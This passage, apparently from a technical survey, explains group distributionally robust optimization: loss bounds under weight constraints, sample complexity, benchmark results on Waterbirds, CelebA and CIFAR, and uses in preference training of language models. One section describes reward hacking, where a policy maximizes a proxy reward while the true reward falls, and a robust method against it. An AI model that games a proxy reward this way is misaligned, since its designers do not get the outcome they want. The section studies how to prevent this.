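so $L_g\le V+\tau\log(1/p_g)$. For floors and chi-square balls, the argument is the same as for caps: find the largest weight that the adversary can surely give the group, and divide $V$ by it. In a ball, moving from the reference weights straight toward the group's vertex until the radius runs out gives a weight of $p_g+\sqrt{\rho p_g(1-p_g)}$, if this is at most one.

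The table applies these bounds to group B, with each constraint set to give that group a weight of 0.5, and to the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset.

| Constraint | Upper limit on the group's loss | Group B | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | $\alpha V/p_g$ | 2.0 | $8.6V$ for a cap of 10 |
| Chi-square ball | $V/\bigl(p_g+\sqrt{\rho p_g(1-p_g)}\bigr)$ | 2.0 | $3.0V$ for a radius of 9 |
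| Floor | $V/(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon p_g)$ | 2.0 | $2.0V$ for a floor of 0.5 |
| KL penalty | $V+\tau\log(1/p_g)$ | 2.5 | $V+4.45\tau$ |

The constraints differ most for very small groups. As a group's share $p_g$ shrinks, the bound grows like $1/p_g$ under a cap and like $1/\sqrt{p_g}$ in a ball, but stays below $V/(1-\varepsilon)$ under a floor. On Waterbirds, the cap of 10 and the ball of radius 9 guarantee the same effective sample size, about 480 images, but the ball's bound is a much smaller multiple of $V$. This comparison overstates the ball's advantage, because the ball contains every set of weights that the cap allows, so its $V$ is at least as high as the cap's.

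The bound by Mohri and colleagues adds the largest possible loss times the distance to the nearest allowed mix. It also covers populations that are not mixtures of the groups, but it is looser here. If no single loss exceeds 2.5, it limits B's loss to $1.0+2.5=3.5$, even without sampling error.

### The price in average loss

These are the solutions of the running example for $c=1.5$:

| Method | Weight on B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average at training shares |
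|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.14 | 0.46 |
| Constrained | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.55 |
| Group DRO | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

Going from ERM to a weight of 0.5 lowers B's loss by 0.39 and raises the average loss by 0.09. Going from 0.5 to 1 lowers B's loss by another 0.25 but raises the average loss by another 0.55.

The same pattern appears in any problem with two groups and smooth losses. Suppose that the model minimizes the loss under a weight $w$ on B, whose share of the data is $p$. A small change in the model then leaves the weighted loss unchanged, so

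$$(1-w)\,dL_A+w\,dL_B=0.$$

Solving for $dL_A$ and substituting it into the average loss gives

$$(1-p)\,dL_A+p\,dL_B=-\frac{w-p}{1-w}\,dL_B.$$

Each unit of loss taken off B therefore adds $(w-p)/(1-w)$ units to the average loss. This ratio is zero at the ERM solution, where $w=p$, so the first small reductions in B's loss barely raise the average. The ratio grows without limit as $w$ approaches one. In the example, it is 0.6 at a weight of 0.5 and reaches 1 at a weight of 0.6. Someone who cares only about the worst-off group will accept any increase in average loss, but most designers have a limit, and they can use the formula to find the weight at which the ratio reaches it.

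### Less noise from small groups

The other gain is statistical, because weights closer to the data shares leave a larger effective sample. If individual losses have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every group and the $n$ training examples fall into the groups in proportion to the reference weights, the variance of the estimated weighted loss is

$$\sigma^2\sum_g\frac{q_g^2}{n_g}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+\chi^2(q,p)\bigr),$$

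which is $1+\chi^2(q,p)$ times that of a plain average. In the running example, this factor is 1.56 at a weight of 0.5 and 5 at a weight of 1. With 1,000 training examples, the weighted losses are as noisy as plain averages over 640 and 200 examples.

Mohri and colleagues call this factor the skewness, and *Federated Offline Policy Learning* (2023) uses the same identity to measure how far a mix of clients departs from the mix in the data. It enters their bound on the gap between training loss and true loss in a few steps. Replacing one example from group $g$ changes the weighted training loss by at most $q_gM/n_g$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a function of independent examples strays from its mean, using the sum of the squares of such changes. Over all the examples, that sum is

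$$\sum_gn_g\Bigl(\frac{q_gM}{n_g}\Bigr)^2=\frac{M^2}{n}\bigl(1+\chi^2(q,p)\bigr).$$

For fixed weights, the resulting error term is

$$M\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2(q,p)}{2n}\log\frac1\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Covering the whole allowed set enlarges the logarithm. A further term for the flexibility of the model also grows with the square root of the skewness. Over the full simplex, the largest skewness is one divided by the smallest group's share, which is 5 in the running example and about 86 on Waterbirds.

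With very little data, limiting a group's weight can even lower that group's own loss. The losses in the running example arise if the model predicts a number under squared error, A's outcomes are always 0, and B's have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.5. Training with a fixed weight $w$ on B then predicts $w$ times the average of B's $n_B$ training outcomes. B's expected loss on new data is

$$1.5+(1-w)^2+\frac{1.5w^2}{n_B}.$$

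With four examples from B, a weight of 1 gives a loss of 1.88 and a weight of 0.5 gives 1.84, but with five examples, a weight of 1 is better. This threshold rises with the number of quantities to estimate. If the outcomes had 100 coordinates, each with the same noise, and the two means were still one unit apart, a weight of 0.5 would be better for B as long as it had fewer than 450 examples.

### How many examples group DRO needs

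With $m$ groups and convex losses, the algorithms of Zhang and colleagues need on the order of $m\log m/\nu^2$ examples to bring the worst group loss within $\nu$ of the best attainable value. Soma and colleagues proved a lower bound that is smaller by only a logarithmic factor. Zhang and colleagues also point out a gap in the analysis of Soma and colleagues' own algorithm, whose guarantee holds for comparison weights fixed in advance even though the worst weights for a trained model depend on that model. Their replacement algorithm fixes this and still draws one example per step, but it needs more examples by a logarithmic factor.

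These results assume that the learner can draw as many examples as it likes from every group. When the groups have fixed amounts of data, the simplest approach uses no more examples from any group than the smallest one has, so all the groups share the smallest group's error. Zhang and colleagues instead take larger batches from larger groups. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error term for group $g$ becomes

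$$\frac1{n_{\min}}+\frac1{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. On Waterbirds, this would reduce the largest group's error term from 0.13 to about 0.03, while the smallest group's would stay near 0.15. The rates apply to a modified objective that multiplies each group's loss by a scale factor.

The dependence on $m$ is a worst case. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that far fewer examples suffice when only a few groups compete to be the worst. They call a problem $(\lambda,\beta)$-sparse if, for every model, some set of at most $\beta$ groups has losses at least $\lambda$ above those of all the other groups. Their algorithm first draws a fixed sample from every group. At each step, it estimates the current model's losses on these samples, sorts them, looks for a large gap and restricts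 the adversary to the groups above it. Without constants and logarithms, the number of examples is

$$\frac{md}{\lambda^2}+\frac{G^2D^2+\beta}{\nu^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $G$ and $D$ again limit the slope of the loss and the size of the parameter set. The usual bound is $(G^2D^2+m)/\nu^2$.

The new method can need far fewer examples than the old one, or more. Suppose $m=100$, $\beta=5$, $\lambda=0.2$, $\nu=0.01$ and $GD=1$. With 10 parameters, the new formula gives 85,000 examples and the old one about a million. With a million parameters, the new method would need 2.5 billion examples for its initial samples alone. Nguyen and colleagues also have a method for which the number of examples does not depend on $d$ when $\nu$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. In their high-dimensional experiments, they found the sparse structure around the best model, but the definition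 requires it for every model.

Sparsity affects how much computation it takes to find the group DRO solution, but it doesn't change the solution. It cannot help when many groups tie for the highest loss, because the set of $\beta$ groups must include all of them. With $c=1.5$ in the running example, B's loss is at least 0.5 above A's for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so $\beta=1$. With $c=0.2$, the losses cross at $\theta=0.6$, so the set must include both groups. Concentrated weights make the loss estimates noisy, but they can also reduce the computation needed for the search.

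Concentration can also make standard confidence intervals for the model's parameters unreliable. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner with labeled data from several sources but only unlabeled data from the target population. The adversary mixes the sources' relationships between inputs and labels, while the inputs follow the target population. The intervals can fail because the fitted parameters may not have a normal distribution, even in large samples, when one source's weight dominates or when the sources are so alike that the data barely determine the weights.

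The running example illustrates the first case at $c=1$, where the saddle-point weight on B, $(1+c)/2$, is exactly 1. A sample that overestimates $c$ leaves the weight at 1, and one that underestimates it gives a lower weight. About half of all samples therefore produce the same model, and the rest produce models that differ from it in one direction by varying amounts. Guo and colleagues use many perturbed versions of the problem to construct intervals that remain valid in both cases. A cap well below the unconstrained weight would also avoid the first problem, since almost every sample would then put the weight at the cap, as if the designer had fixed it.

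### Accuracy between the average and the worst case

Most experiments report average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which are the two ends of the range. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, measure the points in between with δ-worst accuracy:

$$\min_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_gq_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(q,r)\le\delta.$$

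Here $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group or class $g$, $r$ is a reference mix, and $D$ is a divergence, usually KL. When $r$ is uniform, $\delta=0$ gives the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, and a large $\delta$ gives the accuracy on the worst group.

The DROPS method adjusts a trained classifier instead of retraining it. It multiplies each class's predicted probability by the adversary's weight for that class, divides by the class's share of the training data, and predicts the class with the highest result. It learns the weights on held-out data, so one network can serve several radii.

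They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, after removing images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. Logit adjustment, the closest alternative, also rescales the predictions but is designed for average accuracy across the classes. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Method | Mean over classes | δ = 1 | Worst class |
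|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 69.3 | 43.3 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit adjustment | 77.9 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DROPS | 80.2 | 75.5 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 38.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit adjustment | 43.7 | 14.3 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | DROPS | 43.2 | 25.6 | 8.6 |

On CIFAR-100, DROPS lost half a point of mean accuracy but gained 11 points of accuracy under adversarial class weights at $\delta=1$. Accuracy on the worst class rose by only about 5 points. At this radius, the adversary must spread its weight over an effective number of at least 37 of the 100 classes, so the measure reflects the many weak classes more than the weakest one. The comparison somewhat favors DROPS because it fitted its class weights on a balanced held-out set that the other methods used only to choose settings.

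Wei and colleagues applied the same measure to Waterbirds and CelebA. With four groups and a uniform reference mix, radii of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 let one group's share rise from 25% to about 39%, 55% and 73%, respectively.

| Dataset | Method | Training mix | Equal mix | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 98.1 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
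| Waterbirds | DROPS | 98.0 | 88.6 | 85.5 | 82.8 | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 93.0 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.3 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 66.0 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| CelebA | DROPS | 90.7 | 89.1 | 86.8 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 92.6 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 88.2 |

Accuracy on a mix is linear in the groups' shares, so the table also shows how far the population has to shift before group DRO becomes more accurate than ERM. If the shares move in a straight line from the training mix toward the equal mix, the two methods are equally accurate 59% of the way on Waterbirds and 22% of the way on CelebA. At those points, waterbirds on land make up about 15% of the Waterbirds photographs and blond men about 6% of the CelebA photographs, compared with about 1% of each training set. For smaller shifts of this kind, ERM has higher average accuracy.

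These tests vary the radius used for measurement but not the one used in training. Both datasets have only two classes, so DROPS reduced to a single multiplier, which Wei and colleagues tuned directly. The CIFAR experiments varied the training radius, but over classes.

The trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy also depends on the training method. Retraining only the network's last layer on held-out data with balanced groups gave 93.2% accuracy on Waterbirds' training mix of groups and 92.0% on its worst group. Both figures are higher than group DRO's, and the method uses no adversary.

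### Choosing the radius

A designer who knows which group mixes may occur can list them instead of choosing a radius. Mohri and colleagues note that the worst case over such a list is the same as the worst case over all weighted averages of its mixes, because the weighted loss is linear in the weights. For example, a company could list its user mix for each of the past twelve months and train against the worst of them.

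If only the size of past shifts is known, the constraint can be based on that size. Suppose B's share in the running example has been as high as 35%, compared with 20% in the training data. A cap of 1.75, a chi-square radius of 0.14 or a KL radius of 0.061 just includes that mix. With more groups, a ball of the same radius also includes equally large shifts in directions that have never occurred, and protecting against those reduces accuracy too.

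The cost of a wrong choice has a simple form in the running example. If the model trains with a weight $w$ on B and B's share of the future population turns out to be $s$, the expected loss exceeds the lowest attainable one by

$$(w-s)^2.$$

A weight of 0.5 adds 0.09 to the loss if B's share stays at 0.2, and 0.25 if B becomes the whole population. ERM adds nothing in the first case and 0.64 in the second, while group DRO adds 0.64 in the first and nothing in the second. The added loss is the square of the gap between the weight and B's share, so small errors add little, and a weight that is too high adds as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Real models may not follow this square law. In Oren and colleagues' experiments with topic CVaR, the added loss grew roughly in proportion to the error in $\alpha$.

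Held-out data can guide the choice of radius only if the score reflects the shift the designer fears. Choosing by average loss on a validation set with the training mix will tend to favor the smallest radius. Reweighting the validation groups to match a mix the designer fears, or scoring by δ-worst accuracy, avoids this. The exact training radius mattered little on CIFAR-10, where DROPS did better than the alternatives at every training radius Wei and colleagues plotted, from 0.5 to 2, and across the range of test radii. They also computed the accuracies with the reverse KL divergence to check that the result did not depend on using the same divergence in training and testing.

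Small validation groups limit how finely one can tune the radius. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men. At an accuracy of 88% on this group, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, so the set cannot reliably distinguish two radii whose worst-group accuracies differ by a point or two.

### Enlarging the adversary's set instead

The skewness term can be used to either lower or raise the weight on a small group. Mohri and colleagues subtract a multiple of the chi-square divergence from the adversary's payoff, which keeps weight away from groups with unreliable losses. But a group's true loss may be higher than its measured loss, so the error term could instead be added to the payoff as a precaution. When all the weight is on group $g$, that term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, as is the adjustment Sagawa and colleagues used to increase attention to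 small groups.

Two methods from 2025 take the second course further. They leave the group weights unconstrained and also let the adversary alter the data within each group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae argue that a few dozen examples may not represent their group, so that even its worst-case weight protects against the wrong data. Their adversary may move each example by a distance of up to

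$$\epsilon_g=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

in the space of features that the network computes before its last layer. The label stays the same. Each training step moves an example's features in the direction that raises the loss, brings them back within the allowed distance, and then updates the group weights and the model as group DRO does.

For small distances, the altered loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon_g$ times the size of the ordinary loss's gradient with respect to the features. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues' constants, this gradient term changes what the model learns even when the group weights are fixed, because training can reduce it by making predictions less sensitive to small changes in the features.

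Jo and colleagues tested the method on data in which the smallest group itself changes. In CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear them in the test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colors, the test rotates the smallest group's digits by 90 degrees. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent:

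| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Enlarged set, original | Group DRO, shifted | Enlarged set, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 75.1 | 65.9 / 74.0 | 71.8 / 75.0 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 / 92.7 | 90.8 / 92.6 | 91.7 / 94.9 | 93.7 / 94.6 |
| CelebA | 89.3 / 92.6 | 90.4 / 92.7 | 59.8 / 92.4 | 72.1 / 91.3 |

The glasses lowered group DRO's accuracy on CelebA's worst group by almost 30 points. Group DRO's guarantee covers any mix of the groups but assumes that the data within each group stay the same. The enlarged set recovered 12 of those points and lowered average accuracy by about one point. It made little difference on the original data.

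Group DRO did better on the shifted Waterbirds than on the original because Jo and colleagues had corrected labels in the shifted version. The original dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. With those labels corrected and no shift, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 94.1% instead of 90.6%, and the enlarged set reached 95.1%. Part of the worst-group error in earlier Waterbirds experiments may therefore come from wrong labels.

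Like any other radius, the distance $\epsilon$ is difficult to choose, and Jo and colleagues choose it without shifted data. They arrange each group's training examples along a line so that similar ones are close together, hold out the fifth at one end, and train on the rest. They repeat this with the other end and keep the value of $\epsilon$ that gives the best accuracy on the smallest group. The held-out examples differ systematically from the training examples, so the procedure imitates a shift within the group, though perhaps not the one that will occur.

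Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, penalize the adversary's changes to the data instead of limiting them. The adversary alters each example to raise its loss, with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of distance. They predicted incomes in the Adult census data for six groups, defined by race and income level. The training data represented all levels of education equally, while the test data kept their natural proportions. Over ten trials, their method's average accuracy across the groups was 71.5%, compared with 69.5% for group DRO and 54.7% for ERM. Its worst-group accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 56.1% for group DRO, 8.2% for ERM and 2.9% for robust training that ignored the groups.

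The 5-point gain over group DRO is less certain than the gap to ERM, because the standard deviation between trials was 6.1 points for the new method and 3.9 for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% for every value of $\gamma$ that Konti and colleagues tried, from 0.0001 to 8. They take this as a sign that $\gamma$ needs little tuning, but the fixed number of small steps, 100 per example, may instead have limited the alterations more than $\gamma$ did.

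A method can enlarge the groups' distributions and also limit their weights. The general form of Jo and colleagues' allowed set has a separate radius for the weights, but they set it to infinity and did not test a finite value. It is therefore unclear how much of the protection within groups would remain if a small group's weight were limited.

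## What happens when the groups are people's preferences or competing rewards?

Developers fine-tune language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the language model, known as the policy, then learns to produce answers that score well. When people disagree, a single reward model fits their average choices, so the majority largely determines what the policy learns. Max-min training gives each group of people its own reward model and lets an adversary weight the groups:

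$$\max_\pi\min_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_gq_gR_g(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $R_g(\pi)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers under group $g$'s reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The same formula applies to competing goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with one reward for each goal.

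### Training on the least satisfied group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed this objective after proving that a policy trained with a single reward model falls short of the best policy for a given group by at least a certain amount. This minimum gap grows as the group's share of the feedback shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

The method does not need group labels. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each policy update then finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains on that group's reward alone, so the adversary is always at a vertex because nothing limits its weights.

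Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators and the judge. Each of three datasets combined two groups with different tastes, and the baselines trained a single reward model on different proportions of the two. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against the original one, for the first group and then the second:

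| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 baseline, and the average of the two groups also rose. With 50 test prompts, the sampling error on a single win rate is about 7 points, so the small gains for the larger group could be noise. The baselines also lacked separate reward models. A policy trained on the plain average of the two groups' rewards might have done as well, so the table doesn't show that the adversary caused the gain.

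### Two KL penalties with different effects

The KL term in the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, which restrains the learner, whereas the KL penalty on group weights discussed earlier restrains the adversary. With only the policy penalty, the objective is still linear in $q$, so the adversary can still put all its weight on one group.

Suppose that a chatbot can give a short or a long answer, and that it starts out giving each half the time. Let $p$ be its probability of giving a long one. The brevity group has an average reward of $1-p$ and the detail group has $p-d$, where the constant $d$ makes the detail group harder to please. If the detail group has weight $w$, the best policy under the KL penalty is

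$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2w-1)/\beta}}.$$

By the earlier test for a one-group solution, the detail group can hold all the weight if it is no better off than the brevity group under the detail group's own best policy. For $d=0.5$, this requires $p\le0.75$ at $w=1$, which holds when $\beta$ is above about 0.91.

| Policy penalty $\beta$ | Penalty on weights $\tau$ | Weight on detail group | Probability of a long answer | Reward, brevity group | Reward, detail group |
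|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 2 | None | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

A stronger policy penalty thus concentrates the weights more in this example. It limits how much the learner can improve the detail group's reward, so that group stays the worst off and the adversary's weight stays on it. The same happens whenever one group is strictly the worst off under the starting model and the penalty is strong enough. The last row adds a KL penalty on the weights, measured from equal weights. The adversary then keeps a third of its weight on the brevity group, and the detail group's reward falls from 0.23 to 0.08.

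The policy penalty also makes the learner's objective strictly concave if the policy can take any set of answer probabilities, so each set of weights has exactly one best policy. If the designer knew the saddle-point weights, ordinary training on them would therefore recover the max-min policy. *MPO* (2025) describes max-min training as a generalization of training on a fixed mixture of rewards, and criticizes both as unstable and expensive.

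### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without reward models. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}}.$$

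It falls as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The adversary weights the groups' average losses and may choose any weights in the simplex. It updates the weights as in group DRO, except that the algorithm samples groups in proportion to their data and scales up the losses of small groups to compensate. As in group DRO, every weight stays positive but can shrink toward zero.

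The prompt also identifies the group, so an unrestricted policy could serve each group separately, without conflict. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the policy that is best for every group separately also solves the max-min problem with a KL penalty on the policy. It follows directly, although they do not say so, that the adversary puts all its weight on one group if that group's best attainable value is lower than every other group's. The policy could then serve the other groups less well without changing the worst case, so the policy in their proof is only one of many solutions. In practice the groups share the model's parameters, so improving performance for one group can harm another.

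They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five runs, a version of the method with a squared loss gave the worst-off country a lower loss and higher accuracy than its non-robust counterpart did, and it narrowed the gap between countries. The adversary raised the weights of two countries on which the model was weak before preference training and lowered the other three. In synthetic tests with two groups, the method outperformed simple reweighting by group size by a smaller margin when the groups differed only in size, as expected, because correcting for size then removes most of the imbalance.

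Ramesh and colleagues warn that the free adversary may be too conservative and lower average performance, so they propose a variant equivalent to the floor described earlier. They leave the choice of its strength to future work.

The DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, not how satisfied the group is. The lowest attainable loss on a comparison is 0.33 if 90% of the group's members prefer the same answer, and 0.67 if only 60% do. An adversary using these losses will give more weight to a group whose members disagree with each other, unless the designer first subtracts each group's lowest attainable loss.

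### APPA and weights from past rewards

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) replaces the jump to the worst-off group with a gradual rule. Groups keep their preference data private and send only rewards between 0 and 1 to a central server. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's past rewards and sets the group's weight $a_g$ in proportion to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. This softmax rule is the adversary's best reply under a KL penalty with coefficient 0.1 if the loss is $1-h_g$ and the reference weights are equal. Every group keeps some weight, but possibly very little. A group whose average reward is 0.1 below another's gets 2.7 times the other group's weight, and a group 0.5 below gets 148 times as much.

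The policy then trains on a combined reward for each answer,

$$\log\left(\frac1m\sum_ge^{a_gr_g}\right),$$

where $r_g$ is the group's reward for that answer. The influence of each reward is proportional to $a_ge^{a_gr_g}$. Since the exponent lies between 0 and 1, the exponential changes the relative influence of two groups by a factor of at most 2.7. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, APPA switches to their plain average.

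Srewa and colleagues tested three small language models on two collections of surveys. The groups are countries in GlobalOpinionQA and demographic groups within the United States in OpinionQA. One task was to predict how a group's answers would divide among the options, and the other was to rank the options. The table gives results for the largest model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the average score over groups followed by the worst group's score. Higher scores are better.

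| Task | Worst group only | Equal weights | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares of answers | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, ranking | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| US groups, shares of answers | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| US groups, ranking | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

APPA had the best average in every row. In the last row, training only on the worst-off group gave that group a higher score than APPA did, as it also did on that task with Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model (0.237 compared with 0.230). When Qwen predicted shares of answers for US groups, worst-group training also had the higher average (0.823 compared with 0.780). Ranking was difficult for every method. For two of the three models, the worst US group's ranking score was slightly higher before reinforcement learning than after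 any version of it.

Training on the worst-off group often left that group worse off than APPA did, which is odd because an exact max-min solution has the highest possible worst-group reward. The shortfall must come from imperfect optimization, a difference between training and test data, or a different objective. The objective may well differ, because the server's formula appears to take the minimum separately for each answer. If so, the policy maximizes the average of those minimums rather than the lowest group average. The tables also do not report variation between runs, and the scores measure agreement with a model's predictions of the groups' answers rather than with the survey answers themselves.

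Srewa and colleagues say that both earlier methods update the policy on a single worst-off group at each step. That is true of MaxMin-RLHF, but the method of Ramesh and colleagues gives some weight to every group. The experiments therefore compare APPA with the more extreme rule, which puts all the weight on the worst-off group.

### An adversary that chooses the reward

When the designer has only one reward and doubts it, the adversary can choose among rewards that resemble it. A proxy reward is a measurable substitute for what the designer wants. A policy that maximizes the proxy may do worse on the true reward than the policy it started from, a failure known as reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under a reference policy.

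Their formula for the worst case has a short derivation. Scale the proxy $P$ and the true reward $R$ to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy. Any allowed reward then has the form

$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,U,$$

where $U$ also has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with $P$. The adversary controls only $U$. Let $a$ be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let $\chi^2$ be the chi-square divergence between the situations and actions that occur under the two policies. The part of this shift that is uncorrelated with the proxy has squared size $\chi^2-a^2$. The adversary makes $U$ point directly against that part, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lowest possible true reward is

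$$ra-\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}.$$

For $a=0.5$ and $\chi^2=1$, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees that the true reward is at least 0.07 higher than under the reference policy. At a correlation of 0.5, the true reward could fall by 0.5. The guarantee fails if the policy does things that the reference policy never does, because the correlation doesn't limit the true reward for those actions.

In this problem, a limit on the adversary produces a penalty on the policy. The penalty shrinks as the limit tightens, and it disappears at $r=1$. In preference training, by contrast, the designer sets the KL penalty on the policy independently of the group weights.

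Liu and colleagues also study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which lets a designer see which features the worst case depends on. They describe the worst-case reward as sparse, with weight on only a few features, but the limits on correlation, mean and variance don't guarantee this. With these limits alone, the allowed feature weights form a curved surface without corners, and the worst point on it usually gives every feature some weight. Additional limits, such as a ban on negative weights, can create corners where some weights are zero, so how concentrated the weights become can differ between environments. Across five environments, they report higher worst-case rewards than with an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy.

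### Limiting the loss of average quality

A designer can also leave the adversary's weights unconstrained and instead limit how much average performance may fall. In *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before a user's question. They wrote the same questions in 24 ways that varied, for example, the language and how much the user seemed to know. They scored the answers on three measures, which gave 72 combinations of measure and group.

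The learner chooses weights $v$ over 55 ready-made system prompts. If $L_j(v)$ is the expected loss on combination $j$, the problem is

$$\min_v\max_jL_j(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\bar L(v)\le1.005\,\bar L_{\text{avg}},$$

where $\bar L(v)$ is the mean loss and $\bar L_{\text{avg}}$ is the mean loss of the single prompt with the best average. The weights $v$ belong to the learner, and the adversary may put all its own weight on any of the 72 combinations.

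This limit is closely related to a floor. A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ turns it into a price on the mean loss, so the learner minimizes the largest loss plus $\mu$ times the mean. Dividing by $1+\mu$ gives the floor objective with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}$$

and equal reference weights. The designer chooses the acceptable increase in average loss, and the data then determine the floor. If the limit does not bind, $\mu$ is zero and there is no floor. In the running example with $c=1.5$, limiting the average loss to 0.55 gives the same model as a floor of 0.625.

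Limiting the average loss gives a stronger guarantee than constraining the weights, which gives only the bounds derived earlier. With a limit on average loss, the optimal value is the largest group loss, so no group's loss can exceed it on the data used for selection. But the limit does not cap a small group's influence, so it does not directly protect against noisy estimates.

Xu and colleagues tested five language models on medical and consumer-finance questions. They chose the prompts using 20 questions per field and tested them on 40 others. The table averages their results over the five models. Lower values are better.

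| Selection | Medicine, mean | Medicine, worst | Finance, mean | Finance, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 2.43 | 2.74 | 1.81 | 2.26 |
| Best single prompt on average | 2.10 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.01 |
| Best single prompt for the worst case | 2.11 | 2.40 | 1.62 | 2.01 |
| Mixture, no limit on the mean | 2.12 | 2.38 | 1.63 | 1.96 |
| Mixture, mean limited | 2.10 | 2.38 | 1.60 | 1.95 |

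Most of the improvement came from adding any well-chosen prompt. Mixing prompts lowered the worst loss a little further, and limiting the mean barely raised it. On the selection data, the mixture without a limit must do at least as well in the worst case as the mixture with one, so the fact that it did slightly worse on finance questions suggests that it fitted some noise. The largest of 72 estimates, each based on 20 questions, is probably partly due to chance.

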